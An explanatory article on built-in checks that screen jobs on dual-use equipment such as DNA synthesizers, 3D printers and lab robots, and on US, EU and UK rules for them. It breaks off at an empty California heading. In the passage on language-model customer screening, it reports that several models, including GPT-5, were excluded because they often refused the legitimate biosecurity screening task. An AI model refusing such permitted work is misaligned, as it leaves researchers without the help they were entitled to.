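# AI checks built into dual-use equipment to block harmful use

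## What a built-in check is and how it works

Dual-use equipment is machinery with ordinary lawful uses that can also cause serious harm. The main examples are DNA synthesizers, laboratory robots, 3D printers, computer-controlled machine tools and drones. A typical case is the benchtop synthesizer, which makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. It can produce segments of a DNA vaccine or sections of a disease-causing virus, according to *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

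A built-in check is a part of a dual-use machine, or a service the machine must consult, that assesses each job and can stop it from running. A job is one request, such as building a DNA sequence, printing a part, running a protocol or making a flight. The idea extends the interlock, a mechanism that keeps a machine from operating until a stated condition holds. A microwave oven's interlock only has to sense whether the door is shut, while a built-in check has to assess what someone is trying to make or do.

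Such checks have the longest history in DNA synthesis. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, introduced screening of orders and customers in 2009, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. In DNA synthesis, the supplier owns the machine and runs the check itself. Building the check into a machine that the customer owns is a newer idea, and a 3D printer is the easiest example to understand.

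### One print job, from file to plastic

To 3D-print a replacement for a broken shelf bracket, someone first draws or downloads a 3D model, a file that describes the bracket's surface. A program called a slicer divides the model into horizontal layers, adds temporary supports where the plastic would otherwise sag, and writes the printer's motions in G-code, a language of very small instructions. According to *Security Implications of Malicious G-Codes in 3D Printing* (Rossel, Mladenov and colleagues, 2025), a typical line moves the print head straight to given coordinates while pushing out a given amount of plastic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the printer laws, sliced a plain rectangular part with a few holes and got 173,490 lines of G-code.

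The file then goes to the printer by USB stick, memory card, cable or network. The printer's firmware, the software on its control board, interprets each instruction and drives the stepper motors. Printers usually have one motor for each of the three directions of movement and a fourth that feeds plastic through the hot nozzle. The printer does not need a description of the whole bracket for any of these steps.

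A check could run at several points, and the earliest is the website that hosts the 3D model. Thingiverse, a design-sharing site, told Tom's Hardware that an AI tool would flag suspicious uploads and a person would decide whether to remove them (*3D printing companies turn to AI to block production of ghost guns*). This limits what people can share but does not control the printer, so it is not a built-in check.

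The slicer comes next, and it has the complete model to work with. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* treats this as the easiest stage for detection. But a check in one slicer does little to block harmful prints if the printer also accepts files from every other slicer. A June 2026 draft of California's printer bill addressed this by describing a printer that takes G-code from a single approved program, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). EFF notes that this needs cryptographic signing, in which the approved slicer attaches a code to each file and the printer runs only files whose code it can verify.

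The same draft described a second design, with the check in the firmware, which would examine every file however it arrived. The firmware receives only a long list of motions, so the shape would have to be reconstructed from them. EFF says many printers have far too little computing power and storage for that and would have to upload each job to a remote service. EFF is a party to the dispute, but its claim is plausible for cheap current hardware. It applies more to the printers people own now than to those manufacturers could build in future. The draft also allowed other designs, including "handshake authentication", provided they worked at least as well.

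Finally, a check could watch the print itself. *C3PO* (2018), an early research proposal, described a recognition module that receives a copy of the G-code, turns it into images and signals the printer to stop if the images show a weapon. A lighter version used three cameras inside the printer instead of the G-code. Cameras remove the need to reconstruct the shape from the G-code, but they can only recognize a part once some of it has been printed. *Software Advances Aim to Curb Illegal 3D Printing of Firearms* describes a commercial product, 3D GUN'T, as combining file matching, firmware and a camera.

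### The general sequence

Checks in other machines follow the same steps. Someone submits a request, and software turns it into a representation, the data the check will examine. A judge, human or automatic, assesses that data. The check then allows the job, holds it for a person to review, or refuses it. If the job goes ahead, the machine carries it out, and a well-designed system keeps a record either way.

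A built-in check is limited by the information it receives. A printer check may see a 3D model or only motions. A DNA supplier receives a sequence and information about the customer, as *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes. In an automated laboratory, the check may receive a list of instrument commands, and its judgment can then be quite limited. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets AI agents run laboratory equipment. Before a command reaches the hardware, the software confirms that the command exists, that the required inputs are present, and that their types and values fall within set limits. It can also ask a person to approve higher-risk actions, and it stores a record of the whole sequence, from the submitted protocol to the hardware's response and the resulting data. But the automatic step checks whether a command is valid, not whether the experiment is dangerous.

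*PEN-STACK* (2026), a research system for AI-assisted genome design, screens designs for danger and uses all three possible decisions. In a test on eight designs, it passed four therapies, refused or flagged three hazards (two toxins and the smallpox virus), and escalated to a human reviewer a design meant to make a pathogen more transmissible. All eight verdicts were as expected, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the developers used the same eight designs to specify the rules, and nobody has measured the error rates on other designs.

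Holding a job for a person to review, rather than running or refusing it, costs money. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that, for each DNA order the automatic screen flags, examining the sequence costs about £0.53 and establishing that the customer has a legitimate need costs £73.

### What a check can judge

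A check can look at the object, the person, or the place and circumstances. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* notes that a DNA order reveals the first two, what the customer wants and who the customer is. The printer laws focus on the object. The test in New York's law, described in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), is whether a file would produce a firearm or an illegal firearm part. The clearest example of checking place is drone geofencing, software that compares the drone's position with a map and keeps it out of restricted areas, regardless of who is flying it or why. Some machine tools have relocation detection, which disables the tool if someone moves it and keeps it disabled until the maker reauthorizes it.

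Everyone would like to judge a user's purpose, but no check observes it directly. Purpose is what the user intends to do later with the thing the machine makes, and neither a sequence nor a shape contains that information. IFP's report on benchtop synthesizers describes an imaginary postdoctoral researcher who needs the full genome of a virus because her laboratory wants to build vaccines from it. Someone with worse intentions could submit the same sequence.

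Asking the customer helps less than one might hope. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, studied customer screening, which means checking who a buyer is and whether they have a legitimate need. Suppliers told them that customers often describe the intended use simply as "research purposes". The screening forms that Carter and colleagues discuss therefore rely on other signs as well:

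- past publications, grants or business plans that fit the order
- sign-off from a biosafety officer at the customer's institution
- government permits to work with the pathogen
- an email and shipping address that match the institution

These are all proxies, and some work poorly in some places. In parts of Sub-Saharan Africa, genuine scientists at established universities often order from personal email accounts, and some highly reputable laboratories have no formal process for getting an officer's approval. Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess a set of flagged sequences from several organisms and came away with "new appreciation for the other side".

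Because these checks take effort, suppliers apply them in tiers. Under current guidance, suppliers should run basic identity checks on every customer, and ask about legitimacy and intended use only when an order contains a sequence of concern, meaning one that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest check compares a job with a list. For files, this usually means computing a short digital fingerprint and comparing it with those of banned files. This takes about a millisecond but recognizes only exact copies. Columbia calls it the industry status quo for printing, and in Columbia's test it did no better than chance. List matching can work well when the target is fixed. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2024) cites the Counterfeit Deterrence System in image software such as Photoshop, which recognizes specific patterns on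 banknotes and stops users from opening, editing or printing the image. However, banknotes are a favorable case because there are few designs and the issuer controls all of them.

A more capable judge measures how similar a job is to anything on the list. DNA suppliers already do this, comparing each ordered sequence with curated collections of pathogen and toxin sequences and passing close matches to human reviewers. Some screening tools also grade the risk; UltraSEQ, for example, sorts sequences of concern into five tiers. For printed parts, Columbia tested a geometric version that calculates how an object's surface would vibrate and compares the result with those of known parts. An employee of Physna, a company that sells shape-search software, said that the technique "is mature, it's deployed" in an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026).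 He also called it "ready to be applied to this problem", which suggests that it is not yet used to block gun parts.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to tell harmful jobs from harmless ones. Columbia built two, one working from points sampled across a part's surface and one from pictures of the part taken at many angles. Both performed very well, as did the geometric method, but the test was narrow. All the harmful examples came from 28 designs of a single kind of part, a device that makes a pistol fire automatically, and Columbia makes no claim to detect designs outside that catalog. The comparable step in DNA screening would be to predict what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles. Able, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, expect screening to include more general predictions of function as the models mature, so general prediction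 remains a proposal.

The most sophisticated judge is a general AI model that reads the context: who is asking, what they say they want, and what they have published. Acelas and colleagues ran the closest published test. They had five language models check customers ordering DNA, using 41 profiles of real researchers paired with simulated orders. The best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialist databases, flagged correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. It cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's final review, versus $14.04 for the fully human process. The models only gathered and checked information, and the researchers recommend pilots in which people still decide whether to ship. The test used models released before November 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. Such a judge might also refuse to do the check. The researchers had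 to exclude several models, including GPT-5, because these models frequently refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

For DNA, list-based similarity search with human review is in routine use, and AI models that read context are in trials. 3D printers are further behind. Thingiverse plans to use classifiers on uploads, and the marketing for 3D GUN'T also describes them. The Harris County District Attorney's Office's *Harris County District Attorney Sean Teare Calls on Manufacturers of 3D Printers* records that prosecutors have been urging the most popular manufacturers to adopt safeguards, which suggests such checks are not standard. Laboratory robots are even further behind. *LabGuard* (2026), which converts safety rules written in ordinary language into guards on a robot's controller, has run only in simulation.

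### Errors and breakdowns

Any of these judges can make two kinds of error. A false refusal is a harmless job that the check blocks, such as a film prop that looks like a pistol. A missed harm is a harmful job that the check lets through. With a similarity measure, the two trade off directly, because a looser standard for a match catches more gun parts and also more props. Better methods can reduce both errors at once, but somebody still has to decide how much of each to accept. California's June draft would have required standards for both rates, but it would have barred any requirement that missed harms be zero. Columbia suggests fewer than one false refusal in 10,000 harmless files and fewer than one missed harm in 1,000 harmful ones, and says that guaranteeing those rates would take datasets 10 to 100 times larger than the one it used.

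Sometimes the check cannot run because the network is down or the judging service has closed. A machine that fails closed then refuses the job, while one that fails open performs it, which keeps work moving but leaves the job unchecked. The printer laws lean toward failing closed. The California act passed in September 2026, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), defines blocking technology as measures that keep a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has evaluated and cleared the file. Read literally, this definition would stop even the shelf bracket whenever the algorithm was unavailable.

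### Who the check faces

How good a check has to be depends on whom it has to stop. Honest mistakes are the easiest case, and a simple check is often enough for them because nobody wants it to fail. *EAA* (2026), a system in which AI agents operate materials-science instruments, sets hard limits on values such as motor positions and returns an error when a command exceeds them, so that the agent can correct the command.

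A casual misuser wants the harmful result but has no special skill and will use the machine as it came out of the box. An example is someone with a cheap 3D printer who has found a gun file online. A check against this person has to recognize the harmful job, but it may not have to withstand much of an attack.

A skilled individual or small group will attack the check itself. IFP has in mind groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that pursued biological weapons. Its report ranks attackers by skill, from novices to people with custom malware, and by access, from limited remote contact to persistent physical possession. Anyone who owns the machine has the strongest kind of access. A state can build its own equipment or obtain machines that never had a check, so a check in commercial products probably does little to stop it.

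These categories overlap. EFF argues that skilled users would find and publish ways around the printer checks, which anyone able to print a gun today could then follow. If that is right, a check that stops casual misusers will keep working only while its maker updates it faster than workarounds spread. California's June draft partly addressed this by requiring that detection algorithms be able to take regular updates, at a pace based on how quickly new gun designs appear.

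## Existing rules and safeguards for DNA synthesizers and automated laboratories

DNA screening developed around companies that sell DNA by mail. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology was dual-use, and private organizations took the first steps against misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that by the mid-2000s these organizations had developed screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily. The industry consortium began joint screening in 2009, and the US government issued its first guidance for suppliers in 2010.

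Mail order gives the DNA supplier a lot of control. The supplier sees both the order and the customer, and if a reviewer has doubts, the company can ask questions before shipping the DNA.

A benchtop synthesizer removes most of this control. The manufacturer deals with the buyer once, and the buyer's laboratory may then run jobs for years. The people running them may not be the people the manufacturer checked, and the laboratory may eventually pass the machine on. The manufacturer also has no shipment of DNA to withhold. Rules for benchtop machines can therefore require a check of the buyer at the sale or a check of the sequence at each job. Sale rules are easier to introduce because they need no new hardware or software, but they do not control what the machine makes afterwards. Rules for each job can control this if the machine has a built-in check.

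### What benchtop machines can make

Laboratories have been able to buy chemical benchtop synthesizers since the 1980s, but these make only single strands of under 50 bases (the chemical letters of DNA). When IFP surveyed the market in December 2024, the newest machines could make strands of about 120 bases. DNA Script's SYNTAX STX-200, the only machine then available that built DNA with enzymes, cost $292,000. Telesis's BioXP 9600, at $418,700, joined DNA fragments but did not make new ones, although Telesis had announced plans to add synthesis. Evonetix and Switchback Systems said their forthcoming machines would make "gene-length" DNA, and neither had set a price.

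A benchtop machine limited to sequences of 120 bases was a poor substitute for a mail-order supplier. In IFP's example, one supplier quoted $7,500 and 40 business days for a 12,000-base sequence. IFP thought assembling that sequence from a benchtop machine's short pieces would be very challenging.

This may not last. IFP worked with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to estimate when longer machines would arrive:

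| Forecast made in 2024 | Central estimate | Middle half of the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First benchtop machine that makes 5,000 bases | September 2028 | August 2027 to May 2030 |
| First benchtop machine that makes 10,000 bases | July 2030 | July 2028 to January 2033 |
| Cheapest 5,000-base machine in 2030 | $190,000 | $112,000 to $298,000 |
| 5,000-base machines sold worldwide by 2030 | 54 | 11 to 172 |

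If these forecasts are roughly right, the machines on sale in 2026 are still well short of 5,000 bases. The case for faster progress rests partly on enzymatic methods, which in large central facilities make about one error in 70,000 bases, compared with one in 7,500 for the chemical method. IFP thinks benchtop machines could see a similar gain. AI design tools are also increasing demand, because researchers can now design proteins faster than they can make and test them. But mail-order suppliers already sell close to cost and can adopt the same advances, while a benchtop buyer has to pay for the machine up front and keep buying reagents, the chemicals it consumes.

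Because sales are forecast to be low, a rule adopted before long-sequence machines reach the market would have few old machines to deal with, but adopting it ten years later might mean leaving many of them unchecked.

Some benchtop machines already check each job. IFP reports that SecureDNA, a screening service, has implemented a system in which the machine needs a digital certificate for each sequence before it will start. A central server issues the certificate after screening the sequence. This shows that checking every job is feasible, but not how common it is. Voluntary screening among DNA suppliers and machine makers also appears to be incomplete, since the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of the two groups combined to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

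### Which rules reach the sale and which reach the job

| Rule | Date | Latest status | Sale of the machine | Each job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Before 2025 | In force | Exports only | No |
| US health department guidance | October 2023 | Voluntary; partly superseded once the 2026 policy is fully in force | Yes | Yes |
| US federal framework | April 2024 | Replaced in November 2026 | Yes, for federally funded buyers | Yes, from October 2026 |
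| US national policy | November 2026 | Phasing in until October 2027 | Yes, for federally funded buyers | Yes, on new machines |
| S. 3741 (US bill) | January 2026 | Not enacted | Yes | Not explicitly |
| EU Biotech Act | December 2025 | Proposal, still in negotiation in July 2026 | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| UK guidance | October 2024 | Guidance only | Yes | Covers users, without legal force |

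Export controls were the only laws that applied to benchtop synthesizers when IFP reviewed the field in 2024. The United States and the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, list machines designed to make or assemble more than 1,500 bases, as well as software that helps such machines produce working genetic elements. An exporter generally needs a license to send a listed machine outside the group. The controls do not cover domestic sales, and DNA Script's 120-base machine is far below the threshold. IFP also doubts that members apply the rules consistently and notes that exporters have already broken them.

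### The United States, from guidance to a condition of funding

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised its 2010 guidance in October 2023, partly because benchtop machines had spread. The Federal Register notice (2023) also points out that laboratories can now convert one type of nucleic acid into another, such as RNA into DNA. Limiting the guidance to double-stranded DNA, as in 2010, therefore no longer made much sense.

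The 2023 guidance is voluntary and covers both the sale of DNA synthesizers and the sequences they make. Manufacturers should verify that their customers are legitimate, and their machines should identify sequences of concern before making them, according to a companion guide from ASPR, the preparedness office within HHS. Suppliers should verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern, and all parties should keep records of each transfer. The guidance also recommends that synthesizers have a data-logging function.

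The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI, made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Funding recipients would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers and manufacturers that followed the framework. Manufacturers would have to screen the customers who ordered machines. From October 13, 2026, they would also have to build in the ability to screen sequences "as a required step before synthesizing the sequence", according to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024).

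On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that gave agencies 90 days to revise or replace the framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening. The government's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, then carried a notice that a new version would follow, but the 90 days passed without one. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argued that the order had created uncertainty instead of strengthening oversight. Manufacturers were still waiting for the replacement when the October 2026 date for built-in screening passed.

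The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the policy again works through research funding. Recipients of federal life sciences money may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier has to do the following:

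- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy requires benchtop machines to have a built-in check that blocks any job a verified screener has not authorized, even if the check fails. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

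The 2024 framework already required built-in screening, so on paper the new policy adds less than NTI suggests. NTI credits the policy with going further than the framework, which it describes as covering the sale of the machines. The bigger change is in who verifies compliance. Suppliers previously mostly attested to their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a briefing for research institutions. Now NIST will set the standards and verify the screeners, while HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of approved suppliers. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and run adversarial tests on both screeners and suppliers.

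A recipient that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the whole institution can be penalized for one researcher's violation. These penalties give universities a strong reason to control who buys a synthesizer, but they do little about machines already in laboratories.

In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on coverage in *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers only new machines, while many existing ones remain open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back, but does not require it. Today's machines make short strands, which limits the danger for now. The danger would be more serious if the forecast long-sequence machines went on sale before the rule took effect.

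Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thinks its 50-nucleotide threshold leaves room for evasion. He also notes that it binds only federally funded researchers, though he hopes companies will respond by screening everyone. That may well happen among suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers, because running two systems is a nuisance. NTI is less hopeful about suppliers with only private customers, which have little reason to pay for screening.

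NIST has a great deal to do in a short time, and Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that the funding was uncertain. The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027. A later administration could change it because it is executive policy, as happened to the 2024 framework.

### The bills in Congress

A statute could cover private buyers and would be harder to undo. The main Senate proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, or S. 3741. Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on January 29, 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to write binding rules for "covered providers", which include companies that sell synthetic DNA to people in the United States, companies that make and sell synthesis equipment, and resellers of that equipment.

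Covered providers would have to screen their customers and check for every sequence on a government list. The Commerce Department would audit them and test them at random intervals, and could revoke the approved status of those that failed to improve. The bill also provides for a shared system to detect orders split among several suppliers. Suppliers would submit information to the system in a privacy-preserving form to protect customers' trade secrets. Violators would face civil penalties.

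The bill also includes measures to limit the burden on ordinary research. Universities and other institutions with a good record could get faster review, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. Suppliers could ask the government for help with ambiguous results. The department would have to update the rules at least every two years.

S. 3741 plainly covers the sale of a benchtop machine, but its effect on each job run on the machine is less clear. A manufacturer is a covered provider, and covered providers must "implement screening protocols for all sequences of concern". The Commerce Department could read this as requiring a check inside the machine. However, the bill's provisions on audits and split orders refer to "orders", and a sequence that a researcher enters into a machine the laboratory already owns is not obviously an order. *Senate Bill Would Establish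 Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026), a law firm summary, also describes a duty on gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and does not mention jobs on a machine. Unless Congress clarifies this, regulators would have to settle it. The November 2026 policy is much more explicit about jobs but covers far fewer buyers.

Neither S. 3741 nor its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, had become law by November 12, 2026. The Senate referred S. 3741 to its Commerce Committee on the day Cotton introduced it. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already planning for the next one. It wants sponsors to merge the two bills and apply verified screening to every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. It also wants the merged bill to cover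 sales to foreign customers, which S. 3741 does not.

There are several competing bills. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, lists three more:

- the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, under which NIST would develop technical standards for screening
- the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would make screening mandatory and limit federal agencies to verified suppliers
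- the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, which would set screening requirements for suppliers

Support for some form of mandatory screening is unusually broad. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole American market, which makes sense because firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense. In June 2026, a group of life scientists and AI and biotechnology developers called on legislators to require screening for both synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it, in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to this industry support, bipartisan agreement on national security, and recent biosecurity incidents. But she lists congressional gridlock among the main obstacles and warns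 that the industry could gain too much influence over its own regulator.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed that December, mostly concerns the competitiveness of the health biotechnology industry, including faster clinical trials and easier access to finance. Its explanatory memorandum covers the case for screening in a few lines. Some EU countries have no rules on screening products with serious potential for misuse, such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens, and the rules of others conflict. The Commission argues that these gaps and conflicts raise compliance costs, put some firms at a disadvantage and weaken efforts to prevent misuse.

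That is close to the American companies' argument about unfair competition. A single EU regulation would address it more fully than the US policy does, because it would apply directly in every member state, whoever funds the buyer. The memorandum's example is DNA as a product. A law about products on the market covers mail-order DNA and can extend to the sale of a synthesizer, but not to DNA that a laboratory makes for its own use, which never reaches the market. To cover DNA made on benchtop synthesizers, the final text would need to regulate how the machines work.

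The proposal is moving slowly. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, decide on an equal footing, according to the procedural summary in the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*. ΚΥΠΕ's *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία*, a Cypriot news agency report, says that the Council agreed its negotiating position on a companion directive about genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs on June 16, 2026. Screening is covered by the main regulation instead, for which the Council was still planning article-by-article talks on clinical trials for July 9 and 10 (Council of the EU, 2026).

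The European Parliament's health and industry committees lead on the regulation. Members have proposed hundreds of changes to the draft report, and one batch, *Amendments 603*, runs to number 857. EU Reporter expects political battles over longer intellectual property protection for some health products. Screening may be one of the less disputed parts of the package, but it cannot become law until the rest does.

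Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* on October 8, 2024. The guidance sets baseline expectations for everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop equipment. Covering transfers is useful because a laboratory that passes on an old synthesizer is not a manufacturer and might not think of itself as a seller. Like the 2023 American guidance, the British guidance is voluntary. The department presented it as a starting point and invited comments to shape later measures.

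Hopkins suggests that American rules could also spread screening to other countries faster than diplomacy, because many suppliers that must screen to sell in the US market will screen everywhere. This seems more likely for benchtop machines than for mail-order DNA, because a manufacturer that has built a check into its product for American buyers would have to do extra work to sell a version without it.

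### Laboratory robots and cloud laboratories

These rules all concern making or supplying DNA and RNA. Gronvall points out that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it, and that screening is only one of many tools. Automated laboratories can do a lot of biology that involves no synthesis.

The American rules described here apply to DNA synthesizers because these machines make DNA. They do not require manufacturers of ordinary liquid handlers to check the buyer or the job the machine will run. Liquid handlers are robots that many laboratories use to move small volumes between containers, heat them and shake them. IFP describes DNA Script's synthesizer as effectively a modified liquid handler with the company's own reagents.

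Cloud laboratories use robots to carry out experiments that customers submit over the internet. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, written for the 2024 framework, has a separate note for cloud laboratories, university core facilities and contract research organizations that do not synthesize and distribute nucleic acids. S. 3741 makes a similar distinction. A cloud laboratory that makes DNA and sells it to customers would be a covered provider, but one that only runs experiments would not, however hazardous the experiments were.

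Some duties still apply to a cloud laboratory indirectly. When it orders DNA for a customer's experiment, the supplier screens the sequence as usual but may know only the laboratory and not the customer. The 2023 HHS guidance partly addresses this by recommending that each recipient's legitimacy be verified when a sequence of concern is transferred. That recommendation is voluntary and covers only the DNA. The laboratory's operator decides how closely to vet the customer and the rest of the experiment.

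In principle, a cloud laboratory should be easier to protect than a benchtop machine. The operator owns the robots, so its check does not have to withstand physical tampering by customers. It also receives the full protocol and the customer's details, and it can hold back the results while someone reviews them. This puts it much closer to the position of a mail-order DNA supplier. However, the operator lacks a good standard for comparison. A DNA supplier can compare a sequence with a list of known hazards, whereas a protocol is a series of steps, most of which are routine in harmless work.

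Proposals for DNA suppliers are much further along than any for cloud laboratories. NTI's plan for Congress names suppliers, resellers and benchtop manufacturers, but not cloud laboratories. S. 3741 could eventually lead to rules for them. The bill would give the White House science office 90 days from enactment to assess federal biosecurity oversight, identify gaps in the government's authority and plan how to address them. It would also set up a testing environment under NIST for new biosecurity tools, which could include checks on laboratory protocols. Neither provision mentions cloud laboratories or would itself impose a duty on them.

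### Experiments that AI agents plan

AI agents make this gap more important. Systems such as PUDA already let agents operate laboratory equipment, but these systems automatically check only whether a command is valid, not what the experiment is for.

Customer screening assumes that a person or institution wants something and can explain why. If an AI agent submits the experiment, the operator still needs to identify who is responsible for the account, and must also consider whether that person knows what the agent requested. A scientist with an excellent record might approve a general goal without ever reading the individual protocols. Their publications would then be weaker evidence that the job is legitimate than if they had written the order themselves.

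Deciding when to check also becomes harder. A human customer usually submits a protocol and waits for the result, but an agent may choose each experiment based on the last, so the work can end up far from the plan that a reviewer approved at the start. A promising approach is probably to compare each complete protocol with the approved project and send it to a person if the two no longer match. Checking every instrument command would not solve the problem, because a reviewer can learn little from a single command. The cost of reviewing protocols would depend on how often they went to a person. Human review is already the expensive part of DNA screening, and an agent that runs experiments around the clock could produce far more cases than a human customer.

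The November 2026 policy would cover one part of such a project. A new benchtop machine would need the same authorization for a sequence sent by an agent as for one sent by a human user. The policy would not require any check on the rest of the agent's work, on liquid handlers, incubators and other general equipment.

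## Existing rules and safeguards for 3D printers, machine tools and drones

DNA screening began with suppliers, and governments later wrote rules around their existing practices. Lawmakers moved first on 3D printers. In 2026, New York and California both passed laws that call for a check most manufacturers do not yet build in. The largest drone manufacturer built in a check that no American or European law required, ran it for about a decade, and then withdrew it in the United States and Europe.

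### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on May 27, 2026, as part of the state budget. The Associated Press reports that about a third of US states already ban or regulate homemade guns without serial numbers (Lieb, 2026). Those laws apply to the people who make the guns, whereas New York's applies to the equipment.

Section 837-aa of the Executive Law defines blocking technology and sets up a process for writing standards. The ban on sales is in a companion section of the General Business Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). Nobody may sell or deliver a printer in the state without blocking technology, but this ban lies dormant until one year after the state issues its rules. (The note that sets this date places section 837-aa in the General Business Law, which looks like a drafting slip.)

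The law's definition of a "three-dimensional printer", according to the New York State Senate, includes any machine that shapes an object from a digital design file by cutting material away. It therefore covers computer-controlled mills, lathes and routers, from hobbyists' desktop machines to factory equipment. The rest of section 837-aa seems to be written only for printers. For instance, blocking technology must stop a "print job" until an algorithm has evaluated the "printing file". Regulators will have to work out what this means for a mill, whose program may describe a series of cuts rather than a finished shape.

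The law also has no exemption for industry. It exempts only buyers who hold both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license, and they must first write to the attorney general, who checks the licenses and authorizes the purchase. Read literally, the law would require an aerospace supplier's new milling machine to check every job for gun parts.

The check must refuse files for complete firearms, unfinished frames and receivers, other major components, and parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The state's criminal justice division, the Department of State and the State University of New York must convene a working group that includes experts in additive manufacturing, AI and digital security, firearms regulation, public safety and consumer product safety. The group will recommend which types of blocking technology are suitable, how well they and their detection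 algorithms must perform, and what safeguards they need against circumvention.

The group can also stop the process if it determines that requiring blocking technology is not technologically feasible. It must report this finding, and the state then has no duty to issue rules until the group decides otherwise. The sales ban cannot start without those rules. Because the duty is only suspended, a later group could revive it without a new vote in the legislature.

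Section 837-aa does not define "feasible", so the group will have to decide how many false refusals and missed harms a feasible check may produce. It is also unclear whether the group could find blocking feasible for printers but not for mills. Industry opinion is hard to judge. The Association of 3D Printing supports the New York law, but its executive chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work".

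The criminal justice division may build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized. It may ask another agency or a research institution in the state to help run the library. Printer manufacturers, software vendors and suitable experts would get access to build and improve detection algorithms. Because the library would contain the files the law aims to keep away from printers, the division must guard against unauthorized access and forbid users to sell or publish the contents.

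If everyone uses all the time allowed, the sales ban will start in May or June 2029. The agencies have 90 days from the law's effective date to convene the group, which then has a year to make its recommendations. The division has nine months after that to issue rules, and the ban follows a year later. Counting from the signing, the 90 days ended on August 25, 2026, but ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) reported that the law would take effect in mid-June, which would move that deadline to mid-September.

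Both possible deadlines for convening the group have passed, but there seems to have been no public announcement that it has met. It may have met anyway, since, as EFF points out, the law does not require the group to work in public. EFF also worries that the group could favor manufacturers' interests over those of users. If the group started late, every later date will be delayed too.

New York's legislature dropped one requirement before passing the bill. According to EFF, an early version would have required sellers to hand over every 3D printer and computer-controlled cutting machine in person, which would have been especially hard on rural buyers. That rule applied to the sale, like those for benchtop synthesizers. The legislature kept the rule that applies to each job, which is harder to carry out.

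### California

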